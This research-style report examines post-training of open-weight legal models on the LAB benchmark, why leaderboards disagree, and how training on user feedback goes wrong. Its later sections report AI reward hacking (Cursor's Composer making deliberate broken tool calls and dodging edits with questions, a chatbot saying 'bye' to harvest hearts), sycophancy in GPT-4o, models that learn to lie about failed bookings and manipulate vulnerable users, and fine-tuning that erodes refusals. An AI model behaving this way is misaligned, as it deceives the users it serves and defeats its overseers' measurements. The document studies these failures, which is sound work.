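### Trajectory's Nemotron models

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). It has 550 billion weights and uses 55 billion at a time. A few weeks earlier, Trajectory had post-trained a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Super, on LAB. It then applied the same data and recipe to Ultra, according to ZenML's *Rapid Post-Training of Open-Weight Models for Legal AI Applications* (2026), which summarises Trajectory's report. The table gives the scores on held-out tasks, which weren't used in training.

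| Model | Criteria passed | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra before post-training | 52% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra after post-training | 83% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 6.6% |

Trajectory said it finished the post-training in under 24 hours with no new engineering. But it had already been using Ultra in early access, according to a post it shared on the day of the release. The 24-hour figure is therefore stronger evidence that Trajectory can reuse its recipe than that it can post-train an unfamiliar model in a day.

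The improvement itself is almost certainly real, because the shift is too large to be luck. Before training, the model's memos typically met 40% to 80% of the criteria, and afterwards most met 80% or more.

The comparison with the closed models is much weaker. Trajectory didn't disclose the size of its test set. If it used Harvey's official held-out set, which Vals AI puts at 120 tasks, then its model's 5.8% score means seven completed tasks, compared with five for Sonnet 4.6 and about eight for Opus 4.6. Seven successes out of 120 are consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 12%. In Harvey's own tests in May, the two Claude models ranked in the opposite order, with Sonnet 4.6 at 5.4% and Opus 4.6 at 4.2%. By those figures, Trajectory's model would have beaten both.

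Results for individual practice areas are even less reliable. Ultra's biggest gain was 52 percentage points in immigration law, and Super's was 33 points in environmental law. The 120 tasks are spread evenly over 24 areas, so each area has only five, and improving two or three failed memos could produce a gain like Ultra's. Grupen and colleagues concluded from their own breakdown that no single model leads in every kind of legal work, and reported that GPT-5.5 led in one group of practice areas. That may be true, but GPT-5.5's overall rate was 2.1%, or two or three tasks out of 120, so its lead could be due to a single memo.

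Trajectory has published little about how it trained the model. Its announcement described LAB as containing experts' trajectories as well as tasks, so the training may have used imitation of worked examples, reinforcement learning or both. ZenML notes that Trajectory also has not disclosed how much data and computing it used, and that it is unclear whether anyone adjusted the closed models' instructions to suit the test. Without such adjustments, the comparison would favour Trajectory's model, which had been trained on this kind of task.

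Trajectory has reportedly also raised the score of a much smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, from 0% to 8.3%, the same as the score reported for Claude Opus 5.5. Nvidia released Lightning in August with 30 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Lightning is about a twentieth of Ultra's size, so its result would be more impressive than Ultra's. But 8.3% of 120 tasks is only ten tasks, and the score means little without the test set and the grader.

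### Two better-documented models

Applied Compute, another company that post-trains models for customers, worked with Harvey on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from Z.AI. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) gives far more detail than Trajectory did. The test set had 180 tasks with roughly 10,000 criteria. Reinforcement learning on all the model's weights, rather than on a small adapter, raised the share of criteria passed from 85.3% to 91.3%. The share of tasks in which the model passed every criterion rose from 5.9% to 12.6%, or from about 11 tasks to about 23.

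GLM-5.1 thus started about where Trajectory's Nemotron finished. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of base model can matter as much as post-training.

Applied Compute also looked at what the model had learned to achieve the gain of six percentage points, or about 600 criteria. Learning to use exact figures instead of rounding 1.9 to 2 turned 243 criteria from failures into passes. Always producing an output file accounted for another 185, and inventing fewer facts accounted for 70. In one task, about a planned acquisition, the untrained model made 104 tool calls, failed to build its memo because of a formatting error and met 6.1% of the criteria. The trained model made 42 calls and met 80.3%.

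Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* concludes that the improvements reflect "real legal competence". The agent's exact figures and fewer fabrications support this conclusion. Saving the file doesn't show legal competence, though a law firm would certainly want an agent that does it. Gains like that may also be the easiest to get, and other companies' models may already have made them.

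In August 2026, Harvey announced Tenet, the first post-trained open-weight model of its own, which it built with Fireworks from Kimi K3. Harvey used about 1,750 practice tasks structured like LAB's, drawing on synthetic, public and expert-written material but no customer data. Training took two months on about 150 Nvidia chips. Each training step used eight attempts at each of eight tasks, grouped much as in GRPO.

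The reward combined the fraction of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for perfect work. Partial credit keeps early training from stalling, and the bonus rewards fixing the last error. When attempts at a task had nearly equal scores, the judge graded them again to reduce the effect of grading noise on training.

Fireworks gives Tenet's all-pass rate as 19.7%, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3. This is the largest gain that any of the three projects has documented, but some of it may come from slight differences in how the two models were tested. Harvey ran Tenet with an added tool for declaring the work finished, and took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI. Kimi K3's score later rose to 12.9%, after Vals AI added a similar tool and made other changes.

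Tenet also did better on tests it hadn't trained for. On the corporate law part of Mercor's APEX-Agents, it scored 74.0%, compared with Kimi K3's published score of 58.8%. But Harvey used its own harness, in which Kimi K3 itself scored 67.5%, so the harness accounts for 8.7 points of the difference and the training for 6.5. The result on Redline Bench, a test of contract negotiation from the legal company Crosby, is easier to interpret because Harvey used Crosby's standard harness. Tenet scored 55.5% there and Kimi K3 49.3%. On LAB Contracts, a separate set of 50 held-out contracting tasks, the score rose only from 9.3% to 11.3%, which amounts to one task.

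The next table lists these models alongside leading closed models. The closed models' scores are recent and come from two independent testers, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis (*Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*).

| Model | Date | Test set | Grader | Criteria passed | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, post-trained by Trajectory | June 2026 | Held-out LAB tasks, number not given | Not given | 83% | 5.8% |
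| GLM-5.1, post-trained by Applied Compute | June 2026 | 180 held-out tasks | GPT-5 Mini, average of three gradings | 91.3% | 12.6% |
| Tenet, from Harvey and Fireworks | August 2026 | Official held-out set | Harvey's own grading | Not given | 19.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, tested by Vals AI | November 2026 | 120 held-out tasks | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, tested by Vals AI | November 2026 | Same | Same | 94.6% | 16.3% |
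| Claude Opus 5.5, tested by Vals AI | November 2026 | Same | Same | Not given | 9.2% |
| Astra for Law 6.2, tested by Artificial Analysis | Late 2026 | 120 private tasks | Three models, plus a check for invented facts | 94.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, tested by Artificial Analysis | Late 2026 | Same | Same | 93.8% | 15.0% |

Of the 44 models on the Vals AI leaderboard, 33 now score above the 5.8% that Trajectory's model scored in June, including Kimi K3, which has had no legal post-training. A customer that had paid for a custom model in June might have got a better one by waiting for the next open-weight release. But post-training can improve these newer models too, as Harvey did with one of them to make Tenet. Trajectory can do the same if its recipe works on each new base model, and its quick move from Super to Ultra is some evidence that it does. The evidence would be stronger if Trajectory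 showed that its training adds several points to a model that already scores 13%.

### Why the leaderboards disagree

The all-pass rates in the table can't be used to rank the models, because the testers changed almost everything except the general type of task. When Artificial Analysis launched its version in July, it used its own harness and instructions and left out Harvey's tools for making Word and PowerPoint files. It also required the exact filename and used a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports an all-pass rate of 7.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Two weeks earlier, Opus 4.8 had scored higher than the trained GLM-5.1, which got 12.6%, in Applied Compute's test, the only one both models took. A customer who compared the 7.5% with the 12.6% could wrongly conclude that GLM-5.1 was far ahead.

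A more important difference is that Artificial Analysis now checks each document against the source files and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented or mistaken statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. The change has a large effect on some models' scores.

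| Model | All-pass rate, Vals AI | All-pass rate, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks third of these four models on one leaderboard and first on the other, probably because it rarely makes things up. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher under the stricter rule, so the harness and the judges must also affect the results.

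The check also shows a weakness in LAB as a training target: a false statement lowers the score only if a criterion covers it. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, passes 96.0% of criteria, more than any other model in Artificial Analysis' top 15, but makes 1.68 material hallucinations per task. Training on such rubrics could reward a model for writing down everything that might be relevant, true or not. Applied Compute found that its model made up less after training, but Trajectory hasn't published a comparable figure for its Nemotron models.

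The choice of grader can change the scores even when the rule stays the same. Applied Compute had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 grade 50 tasks with more than 2,500 criteria, and the two models agreed on over 95% of the criteria. On a 60-criterion rubric, 5% disagreement would be three criteria, and any one of them can decide whether the task passes. Applied Compute then tested cheaper graders on only the criteria where the two large models had agreed, and GPT-5 Mini matched them more than 97% of the time. The disputed criteria are presumably the hardest to judge, so GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the full rubric may be lower.

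If a grader wrongly failed each criterion 3% of the time, independently, it would pass a memo that met all 60 criteria only about 16% of the time (0.97⁶⁰). Actual errors go in both directions and tend to fall on the same few ambiguous criteria, so the effect should be smaller. The errors probably also affect models unequally, because a model that meets every criterion more often has more memos that a grader can wrongly fail.

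Testers also combine judges' grades in different ways. Vals AI follows Harvey in averaging the all-pass rates of two judges. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 9.17% means that the judges passed an average of 11 out of 120 tasks. If one judge passed 14 tasks and the other 8, requiring both to pass a task would lower the score to at most 8 tasks, or 6.7%.

For the latest version of the test, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the held-out set that no agent could have met, and replaced a document that didn't match its task. If each of those criteria was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks (14%) would have been impossible to complete. Earlier scores, probably including Trajectory's, may therefore be somewhat too low.

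A fair comparison would run all the models on the same version of the tasks, with the same harness and judges. Until someone does that for Trajectory's models, the most informative number is the change within a single test, which for Ultra is 31 percentage points in the share of criteria passed.

### How much a better harness can do

A change in score on a single test can still mislead if the harness changed along with the model. Applied Compute improved Harvey's harness before it trained anything, by limiting how much text a tool could return, repairing broken tool calls and reminding the agent to produce its output. It also let the agent summarise its work and continue when it ran out of context, which happened in about 10% of GLM-5.1's attempts. These changes alone greatly improved almost all the models Applied Compute tried, but GLM-5.1 improved only after training had taught it to use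 the tools well.

A student project at Stanford measured the two effects separately. The students used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, and split LAB into 875 tasks for training, 188 for development and 188 for the final test. They also used about 200 rounds of automated search to build a harness for legal work. The harness identifies the type of task, links each part of the output to a source document, has the model write down its findings before drafting, and sends faulty work back to be fixed.

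Replacing Harvey's plain harness with this one, without changing the model's weights, raised the share of criteria passed from 40.29% to 69.14%. The students then tried to train the same behavior into the model so that it would perform as well in the plain harness.

| Training method | Criteria passed in the plain harness |
|---|---|
| None | 40.29% |
| Imitating work done in the legal harness | 39.91% |
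| Matching the legal-harness model's word probabilities on that model's own work | 37.22% |
| Matching its word probabilities on the student model's own work | 45.85% |
| GRPO with rubric scores as the reward | 67.49% |

Only GRPO recovered most of the gain. Imitation probably failed because the model learned from situations created by the legal harness, which seldom arose in the plain harness where it then had to work. Letting the model practise in the plain harness avoided that mismatch.

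The fourth row is the most relevant to Trajectory, whose SDPO method also uses a better-informed copy of a model to guide the model through its own attempts. That approach gained less than 6 points here, compared with 27 for GRPO. This isn't a direct test of SDPO, whose teacher sees feedback on the specific attempt rather than working in a better harness. But the small gain, together with SDPO's known weakness with small models, suggests that Trajectory's results with a 120-billion-weight model may not carry over to the small models that some customers will want.

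Even with the legal harness, the 9-billion-weight model didn't fully complete any of the 188 tasks. When the students gave the harness to GPT-5.5, the share of criteria it passed fell from 85.48% to 75.63%, presumably because the fixed procedure interfered with a model that could already plan its work. A harness tuned for one model may need rebuilding for the next, which weakens the idea that a company can simply swap in each new base model.

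Trajectory sells improvements to both the model and the harness, so a convincing report would include scores for the original and trained models, each in both the original and improved harnesses. A customer could then see whether it needed to train a model at all.

### Practice tasks and real users

All the LAB results come from conditions that a live product doesn't have. Each task comes with a rubric of about 60 criteria, and a model can attempt it as often as the training budget allows. The documents are all in one folder, and the client's instructions don't change partway through. In the lease example, Trajectory would have only one attempt and one lawyer's edits, and it would have to work out the criteria from those. The Nemotron results show that Trajectory can train a model well once somebody has written the criteria, but they don't test whether its software can extract good criteria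 from what users do.

The published scores also don't show continual learning, though the announcement of the earlier Nemotron 3 Super work presented that work as a way for models to keep improving from feedback, according to a summary by TraeAI. The scores compare a model before and after one round of training, so they can't show whether its gains would survive weekly retraining.

Trajectory's work with Mercor comes somewhat closer to real use, because SDPO++ is designed for single attempts. The model's score rose from 5% to 25% on APEX-Agents, a benchmark with tasks set in simulated workplaces, though Mercor presented the gain as showing what the algorithm could do with "real production data". Mercor doesn't say in its announcement whether the model was tested on the tasks it had practised. If it was, some of the gain could come from memorising those tasks.

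Clay, Rogo and Decagon, which are also Trajectory partners, haven't released a score for any model that Trajectory trained. Results from any of them would be especially useful because LAB's 75,000 ready-made criteria don't cover sales, finance or customer support.

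## Does training on live user feedback improve a product, and how does it go wrong?

The best public evidence that live feedback can improve a product comes from Cursor, a coding tool that Malde cited to WIRED as an early example of continual learning. Cursor has published results for an autocomplete model and an agent. Both improved on what Cursor measured, but the agent also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work.

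### Cursor's autocomplete and its agent

Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, tries to predict a programmer's next change whenever she types or moves the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Cursor wanted the model to learn when to show nothing. GitHub's rival, Copilot, had used a separate filter that estimated how likely the user was to accept a suggestion, based on 11 features such as the programming language. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself on which suggestions users accepted and rejected.

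Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the method in September 2025 with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's real reward also depends on things like the suggestion's size. Releasing a version and collecting the reactions for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours, so the data always came from a nearly current model.

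The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. If they had been accepting 30% of suggestions, the number they rejected would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 that the old model made. That is a real improvement, but as far as these figures show, it came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, not from better code.

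Acceptance also doesn't show that the code was worth keeping. GitHub therefore counts the characters that users accept and keep. It reported in *The road to better completions* that a new Copilot model raised this count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Cursor's agent, Composer, carries out whole coding tasks, reading files and running commands. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but users are much harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes how Cursor added training on real users' reactions. Each training cycle converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights and checks the result on a set of tests. Cursor can release a new version every five hours.

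In a comparison on live traffic, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These are small gains. If the first figure is a relative change, users who had kept 80 of every 100 edits would now keep about 82. Cursor didn't say how many cycles it took to achieve these gains.

Composer first learned to cheat by deliberately making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The training software discarded any example that contained a broken call, so Composer avoided the penalty that an honest attempt would usually have brought. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

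Composer's other cheat was subtler. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The same incentive improved Tab, which scores 0 for doing nothing and so does better to stay silent when a suggestion would lose points on average. Silence is fine for an autocomplete model because nobody has asked it for anything, but a programmer who asks an agent for a change is waiting for it. Cursor's engineers noticed the agent making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward, though they haven't published the new formula or explained how it separates useful questions from those that just avoid a risky edit.

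Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with live users but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real people trying to finish their work complain. This is convincing for Composer, because a programmer soon notices an agent that won't edit, but less so for faults that users miss or even enjoy. Simulation has problems too, as Cursor found when training Composer 2.5 on large numbers of synthetic tasks led to unexpected reward hacking.

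Trajectory has good reasons to prefer edits and undos to ratings, but a model can game those signals too. Composer did so by asking clarifying questions, and neither of its cheats involved a thumbs-up button.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

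Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

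A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 1.0 on quality and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering, weaker one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval makes up a share *w* of the reward, the totals are

blunt: (1 − *w*) × 1.0 + *w* × 0.5 = 1 − 0.5*w*

flattering: (1 − *w*) × 0.6 + *w* × 0.95 = 0.6 + 0.35*w*.

The flattering answer wins when 0.85*w* is greater than 0.4, which means when approval carries more than 47% of the reward.

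| Share of reward from approval | Blunt answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Suppose one team adds thumbs ratings at 30% of the reward, and another adds a different measure of approval at 20%. Each team tests its change separately and finds that the blunt answer still scores well above the flattering one. When the company combines the changes, approval makes up 50% of the reward and the flattering answer scores higher.

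Training amplifies even a lead of 0.025. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the process. If all flattering answers get one reward and all blunt ones another, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between the rewards and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards. If a model flatters 20% of the time before training, a gap of 0.025 raises the rate to 40% with β at 40 and to 75% with β at 100. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7% with β at 40, so one that is already sure of its facts is fairly safe.

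Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting the mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

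OpenAI's pre-launch tests generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new version. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the version won its trial because users came back more often. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them.

Earlier signs had appeared in March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from March and also had sycophancy problems, so the rollback was only a partial fix.

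OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to block an update over bad behaviour even when users seemed to like it. Its expert testers had sensed a problem that every metric missed, which is a good argument for expert review, but it is a single example. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how many good updates the new policy would block.

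In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs up, but users returned more often to the flattering model.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which is to penalize the model for agreeing with a false belief. The penalty is just high enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model this way. The penalty also needs software that can reliably detect agreement, and a model might learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

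### A controlled test at Meta

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show the effect of the ratings alone. An experiment at Meta comes closer to isolating that effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to "love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to messages. They tried each version on at least a million live prompts.

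| | No weight on love | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total reward weight | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The feedback training increased the rate at which users sent hearts by 28%, but it also reduced helpfulness by 16%. Only about 0.1% of messages had received a heart before, so the increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, which is a small gain for that much loss in helpfulness.

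The goodbyes were a reward hack. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The high-weight model began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "bye", and did the same after the next message. The reward model also did poorly at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing a request.

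Han and colleagues dealt with the problem by trying several weights and choosing a lower one. The moderate version showed no obvious cheating, though its goodbyes had nearly tripled. They suggest it would be better to reward hearts only when the answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A model trained on user feedback can also learn to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small open-weight models on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. Some of them were gullible or dependent, and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned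 to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice, because this earned the most reward.

In another scenario, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. Admitting the failure brought bad ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

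Mixing in ordinary safety training data didn't help much either, even at up to 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on safety tests, which is arguably worse than no effect because it can make the manipulation harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the manipulation because they rarely include the kind of user the model has learned to exploit.

These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, and the researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiments showed that a model will learn through training to identify such users if they exist. It was still unknown how often real people reward a chatbot for misleading them.

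In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, judgments or actions, for instance by confirming that strangers were persecuting them. Severe cases of the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Real users therefore sometimes give the kind of reward that Williams and colleagues had simulated, although the study didn't train a model on these ratings.

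Excluding a vulnerable minority from the training data probably wouldn't solve the problem. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) finds that people's susceptibility varies with how a model words its message. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which were still measurable a week later. A usually careful person may be easy to influence near a deadline.

A company can test for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they change what people believe or do. The experiments involved participants in the US, the UK and India and covered public policy, finance and health. Counting the tactics is presumably easier than measuring their effects, and a company could repeat the count after each round of training, but the test conversations would need to include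 users like the ones the model might target.

The remedy with the best evidence is to ask for feedback later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots that could see product details hidden from the customer. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer found out whether the product met their needs. Language models played the customers during training. In the final test, 200 real people chose products with a chatbot's help and rated the chatbot before and after learning what they had bought.

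| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first chatbot had learned to exaggerate, for instance by claiming a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots equally good. The experiment was easier than most real work in one way, because customers could learn the outcome within minutes.

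### Who gives feedback, and how the product changes it

If only one message in a thousand gets a heart, the model learns from an unusual sample. At Meta, the hearts clustered in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and after training they increased most in role-play and relationship support. Feedback from people seeking comfort therefore also shaped the chatbot for people who wanted something else, such as a recipe.

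The same could happen in a law firm. Suppose partners do 10% of the work with an agent but make 60% of the corrections, because junior lawyers are less inclined to dispute a confidently worded memo. The model would then learn mostly from partners. The usual statistical fix is to weight each group's corrections by its share of use divided by its share of feedback. A partner's correction would count 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17 times, and anyone else's 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times. This works only if the junior lawyers who speak up resemble those who don't, so it would be safer to have experts review a random sample of memos, including those that nobody corrected.

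Pooling reactions from many people removes individual quirks but not a bias they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who rate answers under the same conditions may all be biased in the same direction, so their agreement proves little. For example, a team whose members all read memos at midnight before a deal closes may unanimously rate short ones highly.

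The product also affects what feedback it gets next, because users stop asking for things they have seen it fail at, as Karanam noted. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of 80 easy tasks and 30% of 20 hard ones, or 78% overall. If users give up on half the hard tasks, a dashboard would show the success rate rising to 83%, even though the model hasn't changed and the product is less useful, completing 75 tasks instead of 78.

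Cursor's Tab could get stuck in a similar way. Once the model stops showing a certain kind of suggestion, it gets no more data on whether users would accept it. Collecting that data requires showing a few doubtful suggestions, which the method allows because it relies on some randomness in the model's behavior.

The standard remedy for drift in users' requests is a fixed set of test tasks that is kept out of training and includes the hard requests people have given up on. Cursor runs such tests before each release. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests new ones offline, with its own staff and on live traffic. A fixed test will detect that a model has become worse at old tasks, but as OpenAI discovered, it won't detect a fault that nobody thought to measure.

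### Which failures matter in legal work

Unlike the simulated traveller, who couldn't see that the booking had failed, a lawyer can open the lease and check the deadline. If she does so reliably, an agent gains little by inventing one. But she uses the agent partly to avoid reading everything, so treating unedited memos as successes could reward the agent for memos that merely look trustworthy. Software can partly fix this without relying on her diligence, by comparing the memo's claim to have covered every amendment with the trace's list of files the agent opened.

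The most likely failure may be the one Cursor saw with clarifying questions. If a memo says the parties "should confirm the notice deadline", the lawyer has nothing to correct, so an agent trained on corrections might learn to hedge whenever the documents are complicated. Cursor caught its version of the problem by tracking how often the agent made edits. A law firm could likewise track how many memos give a definite date, and a rubric that requires the date would penalise hedging directly.

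Flattery is a smaller danger when the agent reports dates than when it gives opinions. A partner who asks how strong the client's case is may prefer an encouraging answer, and a court might not settle the question for years. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worst when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, since raters tend to favour their own beliefs. They haven't tested this, but almost all product feedback works this way, including a lawyer's edits. A firm could check for sycophancy by giving the agent the same lease twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with a hint at the wrong deadline, and comparing the memos. Since Trajectory's updates go through the customer's own tests, this check will happen only if the customer thinks of it.

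Customer support looks riskier than law. Decagon's agents talk to the general public, and a return passed to a human counts as a failure. An agent could reduce handovers by handling returns better, or by persuading shoppers to give up on them. No public report suggests that Decagon's agents discourage returns, but the incentive resembles the one in the booking experiment. The company could fairly easily collect a delayed measure, since it can see whether the refund was paid and whether the shopper wrote again within a week.

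Cursor's monitoring also benefits from a huge number of users, most of whom react within an hour. A law firm with a few hundred sessions a day would need longer to notice that its agent had started to hedge. It could compensate by having a lawyer read a random sample of memos. If a fault affects 2% of memos, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty memo (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Reading them at half an hour each would take 75 hours, which a firm could manage every few months but not after every weekly update.

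## What happens to safeguards, privacy and accountability when a model keeps changing?

The lease agent began as a general open-weight model whose developer had trained it to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon. Further training on leases can weaken those refusals, even if every lease is harmless, and can erode skills the lawyers still need.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

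In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Training on ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened them, though less. In 2024, He and colleagues found that some harmless examples do far more damage than others. After training on one set of 100 such examples, a Llama 2 model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on 100 chosen at random.

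Researchers usually measure the damage as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines what happens when models with a rate near zero are trained on data that contains no harmful requests or refusals. Nothing in such training rewards the model for continuing to refuse, so a change to the weights that improves the lease memos but disables refusals would not be penalized. The paper argues that training on harmless data disrupts the mechanism that triggers refusals, which would also explain why refusals can be recovered.

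Another explanation, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises from earlier research, is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model trained to open every reply with a memo may have become less likely to open with "I can't help with that".

LoRA adapters change a model in far fewer ways than full training does, but they can still weaken its safeguards. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school maths problems caused "substantial safety degradation" in two small models, though less than training on harmful data did. The paper's proposed method preserved refusals much better, but in a separate test with harmful training data, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 63.5% on school maths with it and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA. Customers paying for post-training to improve accuracy by a few points might be reluctant to accept a nine-point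 loss.

Few lawyers will ask a lease agent about weapons, and a criminal defence firm may even want a model that refuses less. Decagon's customers face more risk, because anyone on the internet can type into a support agent. Law firms have more reason to worry about losing related behaviours, such as declining to reveal one client's affairs to another or ignoring instructions hidden in a document. Those behaviours also come partly from post-training, so further training might weaken them, but a standard test of harmful requests wouldn't detect the change.

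### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also make a model worse in areas that seem unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The trained model gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it.

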